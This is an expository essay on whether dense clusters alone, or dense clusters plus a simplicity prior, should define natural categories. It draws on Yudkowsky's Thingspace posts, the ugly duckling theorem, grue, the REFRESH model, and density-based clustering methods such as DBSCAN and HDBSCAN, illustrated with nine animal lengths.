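# Density and simplicity in how people and machines form natural categories

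## What density and simplicity each say about categories

People, animals and machines categorize when they sort things into groups and treat the members of each group alike. Some categories are taught, as when a parent points at a dog and says "dog". Learners have to form others on their own, from unlabelled things. Psychologists, statisticians and AI researchers have asked what makes one way of grouping unlabelled things better than another. One common answer is that each dense cluster of things should be a category. Another is that density is compatible with many groupings, so a good learner also needs a preference for simple ones.

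In *Disguised Queries*, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a factory worker who sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. Nearly every object is either blue, egg-shaped, furry, flexible and opaque (a "blegg") or red, cubical, smooth, hard and slightly translucent (a "rube"). When a purple egg arrives, it doesn't meet the official definition of a blegg because it isn't blue, but it is furry, flexible and opaque, so the worker puts it with the bleggs anyway. This is sensible because about 98% of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium ore, which can't be seen from outside, and so do 95% of purple ones.

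### Points, densities and boundaries

The worker's task is easier to describe if we treat the objects as points. A feature space has one dimension for each measured property, and each thing is a point in that space. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of mangoes on a market stall. Colour runs from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown) and softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), so each mango is a point in a square. A boundary is the rule or surface that determines which possible things, seen or unseen, belong to a category. It could be a straight line across the square, with the good mangoes on one side and the bad on the other, or it could mark off part of the square in any other way, however ragged. The mango buyer has already tasted some mangoes and knows which were good, whereas a learner who forms categories from scratch has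 only the points.

Probability density is the amount of probability per unit volume of the feature space, so it is high where things are common. If a third of all mangoes fall in a patch that covers a tenth of the square, the average density in the patch is about 3.3, against 1 for the whole square. A cluster is a group of points in one dense region, separated from other groups by sparser regions. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), Yudkowsky pictures all the world's birds laid out so that distance matches how similar they seem to people. Robins, sparrows and pigeons sit close together in the middle, with eagles and falcons nearby and penguins and ostriches further out. The phrase "feathered flying things" identifies this cluster fairly well even though penguins don't fly, and there may be no list of properties shared by all birds and nothing else.

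An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the same data. Every learner has one, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) stresses, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of observations but differ on unobserved cases. The bias can be a restriction, as when a learner that can draw only straight lines can never find a circular boundary. It can also be a ranking, as when a learner can draw the circle but tries other boundaries first. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls this second kind a "soft" inductive bias. A simplicity prior is usually a soft bias, a preference held before seeing the data for categories or models with short descriptions.

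### Yudkowsky's two statements

Yudkowsky gave both answers on consecutive days in February 2008. On the 23rd, in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, he wrote that the way to carve reality at its joints, or divide things where they really divide, is to "draw your boundaries around concentrations of unusually high probability density". These concentrations are in Thingspace, his name for a feature space with a dimension for every attribute a thing could have.

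Density is "unusually high" in Yudkowsky's sense when properties occur together more often than their separate frequencies imply. If most people in a country have brown eyes and most have dark hair, then people with both are common, but that alone is no reason to have a word for them. In his worked example, one property has probability 3/8 and another 1/4. If they were unrelated, they would occur together with probability 6/64. The actual figure is 8/64, so observing the second property raises the probability of the first from 3/8 to 1/2. Because of this excess, an efficient code needs only 3 bits to name the combination, compared with about 3.4 bits to name the two properties separately.

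Yudkowsky treats density and simplicity as two aspects of the same fact, and uses them to explain what words are for. Suppose someone coins "wiggin" for people with green eyes and black hair. If the two traits occur together no more often than chance, and no other traits go with the pair, the word wrongly suggests that people can infer some of a wiggin's traits from others.

In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky corrected his earlier advice, saying it is better to "draw simple boundaries around concentrations of unusually high probability density in Thingspace". He explained that he had deliberately left out "simple" earlier because he could not yet justify it.

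The word "simple" is needed because, without it, a learner could follow the advice by drawing a tight loop around each thing it has already observed and calling all the loops together a category. The category "human" would then include only things shaped exactly like one of the people already observed. Nothing above the level of molecules repeats exactly, so Socrates would fall outside every loop, and nobody could infer from the fate of earlier humans that hemlock will kill him. Yudkowsky calls this gerrymandering, after the drawing of contorted electoral districts. The boundary of a gerrymandered category fits the observed cases but has no description much shorter than a list of them. He also argues that possible categories so far outnumber possible observations that a learner has to rule out nearly all the categories in advance.

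Zack M. Davis's *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) describes the harm of contorted boundaries more mildly. People can still make predictions with a "squiggly" category, but the predictions are worse. If the category "blue eggs" includes some red cubes, people will drill for vanadium where there isn't any.

The gerrymandering argument is strong against a learner who treats the list of past observations as the density. It is weaker against one who spreads probability over the area around each observation, because Socrates then lies in a dense region. But the observations do not determine how far to spread the probability or in which directions.

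Yudkowsky himself conceded that even the corrected statement is "a bit chicken-and-eggish". Nobody can assess the density of actual observations without having done at least a little carving first. To find out how densely robins fill some region of the space, somebody must already have decided what counts as one object and which of its properties to measure. (He also wondered why a learner who did know the whole distribution would bother with categories at all.)

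### Nine animals

A small case makes the disagreement easier to see. Someone catches nine animals and measures nothing but their lengths, which in centimetres are

1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 20, 21, 22.

How many kinds of animal are there?

Three groups is a plausible answer because the numbers come in runs of three. Two groups, small and large, is also plausible because the gap between 3 and 6 is much smaller than the gap between 8 and 20. The animals might also be a single species at different ages. Nine animals can be divided into groups in 21,147 ways, 256 of which keep every group as an unbroken run along the line. Yudkowsky's notion of unusual density doesn't help here, because it compares a combination of properties with the same properties taken separately, and with only one property, we can use only plain density.

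One position is that density alone is enough to form categories. The learner estimates the density along the line, assigns a category to each peak and draws the boundaries through the empty stretches. On this view, any doubt about whether the gap between 3 and 6 is real comes from having too little data, and a sample of nine thousand animals would resolve it. Yudkowsky's account of birds is partly similar, since he holds that the clusters exist in the world first and that people form the category by observing them.

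The rival position is that density needs a simplicity prior. Even a perfect density curve could show a shallow dip near 4.5 and a wide, deep one between 8 and 20, and the curve doesn't determine how deep a dip must be to separate two kinds. A preference for short descriptions could supply that rule. Three kinds take longer to describe than two, so the learner should accept the third only if it shortens the description of the lengths themselves by more than the third kind takes to describe.

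"Simple" can describe a single model or the whole class of models that a learner can choose from, a distinction drawn by Sterkenburg and colleagues. What counts as support for simplicity depends on which is meant. For classes, there is a theorem that if the class is not too flexible in fitting arbitrary samples, then with enough data a model's error on the sample is probably close to its error on new cases from the same source. They argue that recent explanations of deep learning, which appeal to the simplicity of the individual model, lack such a theorem. Yudkowsky's advice is about individual boundaries, while his argument from numbers is about keeping the set of candidate concepts small. Someone could accept the argument and still doubt the advice, because the concepts in a small set need not be short.

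A third position is that the contrast between density and simplicity is partly false, because every density estimate already contains a prior. The learner sees only nine points and has to infer the density along the rest of the line. Suppose one learner assumes that the lengths follow a single bell curve. The best fit has its centre at 10 centimetres and a standard deviation of about 8, so this learner puts the highest density at 10. Another learner slides a window along the line and counts the animals within one centimetre on either side. This learner finds three animals around 2, three around 7, three around 21 and none around 10. The two learners disagree about where the same nine animals are concentrated because they started with different assumptions.

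Psychologists faced the same problem in their models of how people categorize. In a prototype model, people compare a new thing with one typical member of the category, and in an exemplar model, with the members they remember. *Categorization as probability density estimation* (Ashby and Alfonso-Reese, 1995) showed that the prototype model amounts to fixing the shape of the density curve in advance and then fitting a few numbers, as the bell-curve learner does. Most of the popular exemplar models amount to building the curve up from the cases, which is closer to the sliding window. *Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process* (Griffiths, Canini and colleagues, 2007) pointed out that this justifies both kinds of model as ways of estimating probabilities but does not settle which one a learner should use for a given category. It also showed that the existing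 models of this family are special cases of a single statistical model.

The contrast is only partly false, because a prior need not be a preference for brevity. The width of the sliding window, for example, is a bias that affects which categories appear. A one-centimetre window shows three separate crowds, and a much wider one would merge the two lower crowds, but neither width is obviously simpler. Someone who holds the third position still has to find out which priors produce good categories and whether a preference for short descriptions is among them.

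### What makes a category usable

The nine animals can be grouped in 21,147 ways, so we need a standard of success to choose between the positions. A usable category does four things for the learner.

- It predicts unseen properties. Some 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium instead of vanadium, and they belong in the rube bin. But in Yudkowsky's factory almost all bleggs also glow faintly in the dark, and the ones with palladium glow about as often as the rest, so someone guessing about the glow should still treat them as bleggs. For the nine animals the test would be whether those under 4 centimetres also share a diet, say, or a number of legs.
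- It extends to new cases. "Shorter than 4.5 centimetres" gives a verdict on an animal of 2.5 centimetres, and the list "1, 2, 3" does not. An animal of 13 centimetres is a harder test for everybody.
- A learner can pick it up from few examples, as a child does who has met only a handful of dogs.
- People can communicate it, so that a listener who hears the word recovers roughly what the speaker had in mind.

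These requirements conflict. Putting each of the nine animals in its own category would preserve every length exactly, but the categories would be useless for a tenth animal. A single category for all nine would take almost no effort to learn or name, but someone who knew only that an animal belonged to it would know almost nothing about its length.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, measured the trade-off between complexity and accuracy in communication, using colour words from 110 languages. Complexity is the number of bits the words carry about what the speaker has in mind, and accuracy is how much a listener learns from them about the actual colour. An efficient vocabulary is as accurate as possible for its complexity. They compared efficiency with convexity, which is one exact way to define a "simple boundary". A category is convex if everything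 between two of its members also belongs to it. Real colour vocabularies are highly convex, but so are the artificial ones they made by shifting every category around the colour circle. Efficiency distinguished the real vocabularies from the artificial ones much better than convexity did. They also proved that an efficient category need not be convex. Their example is a pair of directions for a walker, "straight" (forward or backward) and "turn" (left or right). Each word covers two opposite directions and excludes what lies between them, but a friend who needs to know only whether to turn loses no useful information.

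## Choosing the features and the measure of similarity

The mango buyer records colour and softness, but could just as well record weight, smell or the day each mango reached the stall. Each choice gives a different feature space, and mangoes that are close together in one may be far apart in another. Computing a density therefore requires first choosing the dimensions and the scale of each.

A learner that includes every feature still has to choose how much each one counts towards distance. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* includes every dimension, even redundant ones such as mass, volume and density together. A robin's DNA alone would add millions of dimensions, one for each base, and if all dimensions counted equally, these would outweigh the brown tail and the red breast. Yudkowsky's map of the birds avoids this only by taking its distances from human judgments of similarity, so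 its clusters reflect those judgments as well as the birds themselves.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Including every feature also fails for a deeper reason. Suppose we measure the similarity of two things by counting the classes that contain both, and we give every class equal weight. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a proof that every pair of things is then equally similar. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

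We can prove this by counting. To form a class from n objects, we decide whether each object is in or out, so there are 2^n possible classes. If two particular objects must both be in, we can still choose freely for each of the other n − 2, so any two objects are together in 2^(n−2) classes.

Three ducklings, A, B and C, and a cygnet, D, can be grouped into 16 possible classes, including the empty one. Ducklings A and B share four of them: {A,B}, {A,B,C}, {A,B,D} and {A,B,C,D}. Duckling A and the cygnet also share four: {A,D}, {A,B,D}, {A,C,D} and {A,B,C,D}. For any pair, another four classes contain only the first bird, four contain only the second and four contain neither. If similarity is the number of shared classes divided by the number that contain at least one of the pair, every pair scores 4/12, or one third.

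The same count applies if people compare birds by properties, such as being yellow or loud, instead of by arbitrary classes, provided the properties can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". Three yes-or-no features distinguish eight kinds of bird, and 2^8 = 256 properties can be built from them. Any two birds of different kinds share exactly 64 of these. Birds that differ in one feature seem more alike than birds that differ in all three only if we count the original features and leave out the compounds.

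A learner has to drop the assumption that all classes count equally. One way is to say that many classes are not real properties. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* shows that several versions of this fail. If we discard only the properties that nothing has, the answer is still one third. If we keep only the most specific descriptions, two different things share nothing and every pair scores zero. The philosopher David Armstrong's theory, which accepts properties formed with "and" but rejects those formed with "or" or "not", leaves each thing with a single property, so every pair of different things again scores zero.

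Blumson himself proposes keeping all the properties and giving them different weights. In the example, counting the class {A,B,C} double is enough to make the cygnet the odd one out, because ducklings A and B then score 5/13 while duckling A and the cygnet score 4/13.

The weights could reflect what matters to people, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman held, or an objective naturalness in the properties, as David Lewis held. Blumson argues that either way, logic requires "red and square" to weigh at least as much as "red", and "red or square" at most as much. But these constraints don't settle all the weights. Blumson says "red or orange" should weigh more than "yellow or purple", because red things and orange things are already alike in colour. So to set the weights properly, we need some of the knowledge of similarity that they were supposed to give us.

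A simplicity prior could supply the weights by giving more weight to properties with short descriptions, although the lengths depend on the description language. The theorem gives no reason to prefer this source of weights to any other. The theorem is also less of a problem for density than it may seem, because anyone who looks for clusters in a square of colour and softness has already given up equal weights by counting those two properties and ignoring nearly everything else about the mangoes.

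### The same animals on other scales

Even after choosing the features, the learner still has to choose a scale for each one. Suppose x is a length in centimetres and y = g(x) is the same length on a new scale, where g is smooth and always increasing. The new density is

p_new(y) = p_old(x) / g′(x).

Here g′(x) is how much the new scale stretches the old one near x. Stretching spreads the same probability over more room, so the density falls. With several features, we divide by the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives, which measures how much volume grows.

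For a natural logarithm, g′(x) = 1/x, so the new density is the old one multiplied by x. If there are equally many animals per centimetre at 2 cm and at 20 cm, the density on the log scale is ten times as high at 20 cm. Peaks can also move. A density of e^(−x) per centimetre is highest at zero, but on the log scale it becomes x·e^(−x), which peaks at 1 cm.

This matters for the nine animals. A simple way to approximate a density threshold is to group neighbouring animals whenever the step between them is within some limit. On a log scale, equal ratios are equal steps.

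| Step | Difference in cm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 7 to 8 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 8 to 20 | 12 | 2.50 |
| 20 to 21 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 21 to 22 | 1 | 1.05 |

In centimetres, any limit from 1 up to just under 3 gives {1,2,3}, {6,7,8} and {20,21,22}. On the log scale, a limit between 1.5 and 2 gives four groups, because the 1 cm animal is on its own. When the limit reaches 2, that animal joins 2 and 3, but 3 also joins 6, leaving only two groups. No limit on the log scale produces the group {1,2,3} or a division into three groups.

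Neither scale is wrong. Someone building cages would probably care about centimetres, and someone studying growth might care about ratios.

Ranks have a more drastic effect. Suppose we replace each length with the share of all animals that are shorter, as a school does when it reports exam results as percentiles. The slope of this new scale at any length is the density at that length, so the formula divides the density by itself, which gives 1 everywhere and removes the clusters. The nine animals become the numbers 1 to 9, equally spaced. We can also produce peaks wherever we like by starting from a flat density and running the procedure backwards.

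The one exception is that if animals between 8 and 20 cm were impossible, no one-to-one rescaling could put any there, though it could make that stretch as narrow as we like. But a sample can't show that a stretch is strictly empty rather than very thinly populated. Nine thousand animals would show the density in centimetres very accurately, but they wouldn't show that centimetres are the right scale, so the claim that they would settle whether the gap between 3 and 6 is real is weaker too.

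### Grue, and Quine's answer

Goodman's best-known example concerns the choice of features. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. A learner who generalizes from "green" expects emeralds first examined in 2101 to be green, while one who generalizes from "grue" expects them to be blue.

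"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and examined before 2100, or green and not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

The density of past observations doesn't favour either vocabulary. If a chart plots each emerald's colour against the date someone first examined it, relabelling green and blue as grue and bleen moves none of the emeralds examined so far, because they all come before 2100. Learners using the two vocabularies see the same dense band but disagree about how it continues. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated grue and the ugly duckling as two cases of the same problem and proved a general theorem that covers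 both.

The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that learners always start with a sense of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without such an innate spacing of qualities, Quine wrote in a passage quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Natural kind*, "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different", a claim very close to the ugly duckling theorem.

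In another passage, reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that this sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for people's simple predictions to succeed. He adds that it changes as a person grows up, and that science eventually replaces it with standards further from immediate perception.

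Quine's account explains well why people sort by green. It justifies the practice less well, because selection has acted only on ancestors who lived before 2100, and sorting by grue would have worked equally well until then. The account also gives no special support to simplicity, since selection would favour whatever spacing of qualities helped animals survive, whether or not it gave their categories short descriptions.

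### What survives a change of scale

The best reply on behalf of density is to turn from plain density to Yudkowsky's "unusually high" density. For two continuous features, density is unusually high in this sense wherever the following ratio is above 1:

p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)).

Rescaling x and y separately divides the top and bottom of the ratio by the same two stretching factors, which cancel. Mutual information is the average logarithm of this ratio, or the average number of bits a learner gains about one feature by observing the other. It therefore stays the same under any one-to-one rescaling of each feature separately, including logarithms and ranks.

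Suppose half of a large population of animals are short and light, the other half are long and heavy, and length and weight are unrelated within each half. If we replace both features by ranks, the distribution of each feature becomes flat, so neither shows any clusters on its own. The two kinds are still visible when the ranks are plotted together, because all the animals lie in two opposite quarters of the unit square. The density is 2 in those quarters and 0 in the others, and the mutual information between the two features is exactly 1 bit.

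This is a strong reply to the argument from ranks, but it can't help with the nine lengths, because length is only one feature. High mutual information also doesn't imply separate groups. Yudkowsky notes that the masses and volumes of robins are strongly correlated, so the robins lie along a nearly straight line in the space. Knowing a robin's mass tells us a lot about its volume, but the line has no obvious place for a boundary.

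Mutual information also changes when we replace features with combinations of them. Suppose two measurements follow a joint bell curve with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. They have about 0.74 bits of mutual information. Their sum and difference describe the same animals but have no mutual information, because for such a curve they are independent.

Mixing features can even remove the separation between the two kinds of animal. If we keep length but replace weight with an animal's weight rank among animals of the same length, the points fill the square evenly. Yet how heavy an animal is for its length is an ordinary thing to measure. Grue is also a mixture, of colour and date. If emeralds stay green after 2100, whether they are grue depends entirely on the date, even though their colour is unrelated to it.

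So the learner no longer has to choose a scale for each feature but still has to choose the features. (The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory of conceptual spaces treats concepts as regions of a space, also gave up on defining similarity by the number of shared properties, as Blumson reports.)

### Learning the preferred dimensions

People seem to prefer some features to others. They can easily attend to an object's size and ignore its colour, so psychologists call these dimensions separable. The hue and saturation of a colour are harder to keep apart, and are called integral. With separable dimensions, people learn a category more easily if one dimension is enough to pick it out than if they have to combine two, even when the categories that need both are further apart in the space. With integral dimensions, people find the categories that need both easier to learn.

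Most models of categorization assume the separable dimensions. *REFRESH* (Sanborn, Heller and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that learns them. The model represents a category as one or more clusters, each a multidimensional bell curve that can be stretched in any direction. At a higher level, it learns which cluster shapes are likely from all the categories it has been trained on so far. Before training, it treats clusters as round by default, so no direction is favored.

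Sanborn and colleagues first tested whether real categories could teach a learner such preferences. They measured the colour and shape of objects in 7,955 photographs, covering 107 categories that children learn early. Categories that varied a lot in one colour dimension tended to vary a lot in the others, but how much a category varied in colour was almost unrelated to how much it varied in shape.

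They then trained REFRESH on the category labels and four of the measurements, two of colour and two of shape. To see what it had learned, they fitted its similarity judgments with the distance formula

d = (Σ |difference on each dimension|^r)^(1/r).

With r = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance, which stays the same if we rotate the axes. With r = 1, it is "city-block" distance, the length of a walk along a grid of streets, which depends on the direction of the axes. The best-fitting r was close to 2 for two colour dimensions or two shape dimensions, and close to 1 for a colour dimension with a shape dimension. Distances with r = 2 and r = 1 also often fit people's judgments of integral and separable dimensions, respectively.

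An artificial test shows more directly that the preference comes from the training clusters. Sanborn and colleagues trained the model on six clusters, three ten times as wide as they were tall and three ten times as tall as they were wide. The model came to prefer the horizontal and vertical axes. When they rotated the training clusters by 45 degrees, the preferred axes rotated by the same amount.

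Some evidence suggests that people learn their dimensions too. Three- and four-year-olds mostly group objects by overall similarity, while adults group objects that match exactly on one dimension. In one experiment, participants sorted blended face photographs along arbitrary dimensions that people don't normally separate. Irrelevant variation lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for untrained participants and 0.2 points for those who had practised. Sanborn and colleagues accept that the preference for size or colour may be innate and only emerge with age, but evolution can hardly have prepared people for arbitrary blends of faces.

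The match with human behaviour is less impressive than it looks. The trained model was too slow for many of the simulations, so Sanborn and colleagues replaced it with a small set of cluster shapes. They took inspiration for these shapes from the photographs, but chose them to fit the human results. To imitate children, for example, they made the clusters less narrow by hand.

REFRESH doesn't need preferred axes built in, but it still has a higher-level prior. It starts by expecting round clusters, which favours no direction but depends on the scale of measurement, because clusters that are round in centimetres are not round in logarithms. The model also expects to need only one or a few cluster shapes within a single task. This expectation matters in a classic set of puzzles in which people divide eight objects, differing in size, shape and colour, into two groups of four. People usually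 find a rule that combines two features easier than certain groupings that need all three, and the model reproduces this only when it strongly prefers to use few shapes. That preference resembles a simplicity prior. Sanborn and colleagues say that it could reflect the environment or the limits of human mental capacity, and that they can't tell which from their photographs.

Moving the prior up a level still helps, because experience with many categories can correct a general expectation about shapes, as the rotated clusters show. But REFRESH learned from photographs that people had already labelled. Sanborn and colleagues argue that the labels matter, because the axes people prefer depend on how categories are organized as well as on how the objects vary. Looking only for the directions of greatest variation in unlabelled images will not find the dimensions people use.

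## Finding groups from density alone

Once a learner has chosen its features and their scales, it can use density to find groups. But these groups are nested, so a learner that needs a single list must still choose a level.

### Hartigan's clusters and the cluster tree

The usual definition of a dense group comes from the statistician John Hartigan, whose 1975 version *Beyond Hartigan Consistency* (2015) restates. We choose a threshold λ and keep only the part of the feature space where the density f is at least that high:

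{x : f(x) ≥ λ}.

Each connected piece of this region is a cluster. Two points are in the same piece if they can be joined by a path along which the density never drops below λ. If density is the height of land and λ is sea level, the clusters are the islands.

Raising the density threshold can split a cluster or remove it, but it can't join two clusters. Every cluster at a high threshold therefore lies inside some cluster at each lower threshold, and the clusters at all thresholds form a tree, called the cluster tree. *An Asymptotic Equivalence between the Mean-Shift Algorithm and the Cluster Tree* (2021) gives the example of a density made by mixing two bell curves. The density is about 0.035 at the low point between the peaks and about 0.279 at the lower peak. Thresholds up to 0.035 give one cluster, and thresholds from there up to 0.279 give two. Above that, only the cluster around the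 higher peak is left.

The tree doesn't assign every point to a group, because at any threshold the points in sparser regions belong to no cluster. One remedy is to move each leftover point toward higher density until it reaches a peak. This gives every peak its own category, even if only a slight dip in density separates it from another peak.

*An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (Arias-Castro and Coda, 2024) supports this definition by deriving it from simpler requirements. The paper starts with densities that are constant on each of a few regions, like a terraced hillside. A cluster must be in one piece, must not cut through a region of constant density, and must be denser everywhere inside than just outside. Exactly one tree meets these requirements in the finest possible detail, and under mild conditions it is Hartigan's. The paper then extends the result to smooth densities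 by approximating them with finer and finer terraces.

The requirements are natural for someone who already thinks of categories as dense regions, but people don't always follow them. For example, a tailor who divides a continuous range of waist sizes into small, medium and large draws boundaries through regions of nearly constant density. Arias-Castro and Coda also say they chose to define a tree partly to avoid having to define the correct number of clusters.

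### Bandwidth, a prior in disguise

Kernel density estimation is a standard way to estimate the density from a sample. It puts a small hump of probability on each observed point and adds up the humps. For n observations x₁, …, xₙ of a single feature, the estimate is

f_h(x) = (1/(n·h)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

K is the shape of the hump, often a standard bell curve, and h is the bandwidth, which sets each hump's width. The sliding window that counted animals within one centimetre is the same method with a flat-topped hump.

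With bell-shaped humps, the nine lengths give these results:

| Bandwidth | Peaks in the estimated density |
|---|---|
| 0.3 cm | 9 |
| 1 cm | 3 |
| 3 cm | 2 |
| 7 cm | 1 |

We can read a cluster tree off any of these curves. At a bandwidth of 1 cm, the estimated density is about 0.098 at each of the three peaks, 0.033 in the dip at 4.5 cm, and roughly a billionth at 14 cm. So a threshold between 0.033 and 0.098 gives three groups, and one between a billionth and 0.033 gives two. At a bandwidth of 3 cm, no threshold gives three groups, because the curve no longer dips at 4.5 cm.

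Choosing a bandwidth, like choosing the width of the window, therefore means choosing a prior. A learner using a bandwidth of 3 cm assumes, before measuring any animals, that the density doesn't fall and rise again within a few centimetres. With a larger sample, the learner can use narrower humps and so assume less. To recover the true density, the learner has to shrink the bandwidth towards zero as the sample grows.

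Another option is to fix the bandwidth and estimate the tree of the smoothed density instead of the true one. According to *Topological Data Analysis* (2016), the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n however many features there are, so four times as much data halves it. But smoothing blurs or erases gaps much narrower than the bandwidth, so the learner has to assume in advance that such gaps don't matter.

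### DBSCAN on the nine lengths

DBSCAN, a widely used program that Martin Ester and colleagues published in 1996, counts neighbours directly instead of estimating a density curve. The user supplies a radius and a minimum number of points.

1. For each point, count the points within the radius, including the point itself. If the count reaches the minimum, the point is a core point.
2. Link any two core points that lie within the radius of each other. Each linked set is a group.
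3. Add every other point that lies within the radius of a core point to that core point's group. Label the rest as noise.

Suppose the radius is 1.5 cm and the minimum is two. Every animal has another exactly 1 cm away, so all nine are core points. The radius then works like a limit on the step between neighbours, and the groups are again {1,2,3}, {6,7,8} and {20,21,22}. A radius of 3.5 cm also links 3 to 6, leaving two groups, and a radius of 12.5 cm links 8 to 20 as well, leaving one. With a radius below 1 cm, every animal is noise.

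The lengths thus form a tree. The root contains all nine animals and splits into the six short ones and the three long ones, and the six short ones split again into two groups of three. The user picks a level of the tree by choosing the radius. A radius from 1 cm up to 3 cm gives the bottom level, and one from 3 cm up to 12 cm gives the middle level.

The minimum matters too. If it is four and the radius is 3.5 cm, the six short animals still form a group, but the three long ones become noise because there are only three of them.

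Several methods pick the level automatically, but each adds its own rule, and two sensible rules can give different groups from the same tree. *Fully adaptive density-based clustering* (2014) uses the lowest threshold at which the density splits into more than one piece, which gives two groups for the nine animals. HDBSCAN, a successor to DBSCAN, considers all the radii and keeps the groups that last longest as the threshold rises. It measures the threshold as 1/radius and scores each group by adding up how long each member stays in it. The group of six appears at 1/12 and splits at 1/3, so it scores 6 × (1/3 − 1/12) = 1.5. Each of the two threes inside it lasts from 1/3 to 1 and scores 3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2. Together they score 4, so HDBSCAN keeps the threes and reports three groups if it is set to allow groups that small.

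### How much data the tree needs

The theory is much more encouraging for the tree as a whole. Hartigan proposed a test of whether a method recovers the tree. For each of two separate clusters at the same threshold, the test uses the smallest group in the estimated tree that contains all of that cluster's sampled points. The method passes if, for any such pair of clusters, the probability that the two groups are disjoint approaches 1 as the sample grows.

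Single linkage, which joins points in order of distance and is what DBSCAN does with a minimum of two, passes this test for one feature. Hartigan showed that it fails for two or more. Before the radius is large enough to pick up the last outlying members of one cluster, there is a fair chance that a chain of points has already crossed into the other. (Single linkage does still recover a sizeable part of each cluster.)

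Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent procedures for cluster tree estimation and pruning*, repaired the method and proved that the repaired version passes. At each radius r, it considers only points with at least k neighbours within r, and it links two of them if they are at most about 1.4r apart. The minimum k has to grow slowly with the sample. They also worked out how many observations it takes to tell two clusters apart. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number is about

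d / (v_d · (σ/2)^d · λ · ε²).

Here d is the number of features and v_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The density is at least λ in the clusters and at least a fraction ε lower in the gap between them, and σ measures how much room there is around the clusters and the gap. They proved that no other method can improve much on how this number depends on σ, λ and ε.

A gap half as deep requires about four times as much data, whatever the number of features. A gap half as wide requires 2^d times as much, where d is the number of features. That is 4 times for two features, 1,024 times for ten and about a million times for twenty. The requirement grows with the number of features because the learner estimates density by counting points in small neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood that spans a tenth of each feature's range covers a hundredth of the space when there are two features,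 but only a ten-billionth when there are ten, so almost all such neighbourhoods will be empty.

In high dimensions, the densest part of a cluster can also contain almost none of its members. In a bell-shaped cluster with 100 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the centre. Yet nearly all the members lie about 10 units away, where the density is about 10²² times lower, and most pairs of members are about 14 units apart. *Quantum algorithms for four problems in density peak clustering* (2026) tested how high dimensions affect a method that looks for density peaks far from any denser point. The experiment used 8,192 points in two bell-shaped clusters, whose centres stayed the same distance apart as the number of dimensions rose. The method tolerated smaller and smaller errors, because the densities became so similar that a slight error could change their order.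 This was a hard case, since the added dimensions carried no information about which cluster a point came from.

Real data can be easier to group. If the points lie on or near a surface with few dimensions, as robins do when we plot mass against volume, the difficulty depends on the dimension of the surface. *Cluster Trees on Manifolds* (2013) proves that learners can recover the tree in such cases. This may help with learned embeddings, the long lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text or an image.

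But HDBSCAN doesn't remove the need to choose a level. *GPTrace* (2025) describes a system that uses language-model embeddings to group reports of software crashes that have the same cause. HDBSCAN suited this task better than a method with a single fixed density, but it tended to produce many tiny clusters even in dense regions. The developers therefore added a distance below which the program doesn't split groups. The system tries a range of distances and uses three quality measures to choose among the results.

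### Typical failures and their signs

Even with few features, a handful of stray points can join groups that should be separate. Suppose we catch three more animals, of 11, 14 and 17 cm. With a radius of 3.5 cm and a minimum of two, DBSCAN now links the animals from 8 to 20 cm in steps of 3 cm and puts all twelve in one group. We can detect such a bridge by checking whether a large group splits when we remove a few points from a sparse stretch. Raising the minimum to four also breaks the bridge. The 14 cm animal becomes noise, and the others form {1,2,3,6,7,8,11} and {17,20,21,22}. However, a stricter minimum can also break a genuine connection. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a cluster with a narrow neck tends to look like two clusters in a small sample.

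Groups of unequal density cause a different problem. If the three long animals in the original nine were replaced with animals of 30, 34 and 38 cm, a radius of at least 4 cm would be needed to hold the long group together, but any radius of 3 cm or more would merge the two short groups. No single radius finds all three groups, although all three are in the tree. The problem shows up when the program labels whole areas as noise at one setting and merges obvious groups elsewhere at the next.

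*Mass Distribution versus Density Distribution in the Context of Clustering* (2026) defines high-density bias as a method's tendency to place points correctly more often when they come from dense clusters, and argues that every density-based method has it. HDBSCAN reduces the problem, but Wiredu-Aidoo (2025), in *SPORE*, notes that sparse groups may not last long enough in its tree to be kept. His program records the distances between neighbouring members of each group as the group grows, and rejects new points that are too far away compared with those distances. It then assigns each leftover point to the nearby group with the most members among that point's nearest neighbours. Across 28 datasets, it recovered known groups significantly better than the established density methods. The improvement comes from also assuming that each group has its own typical spacing.

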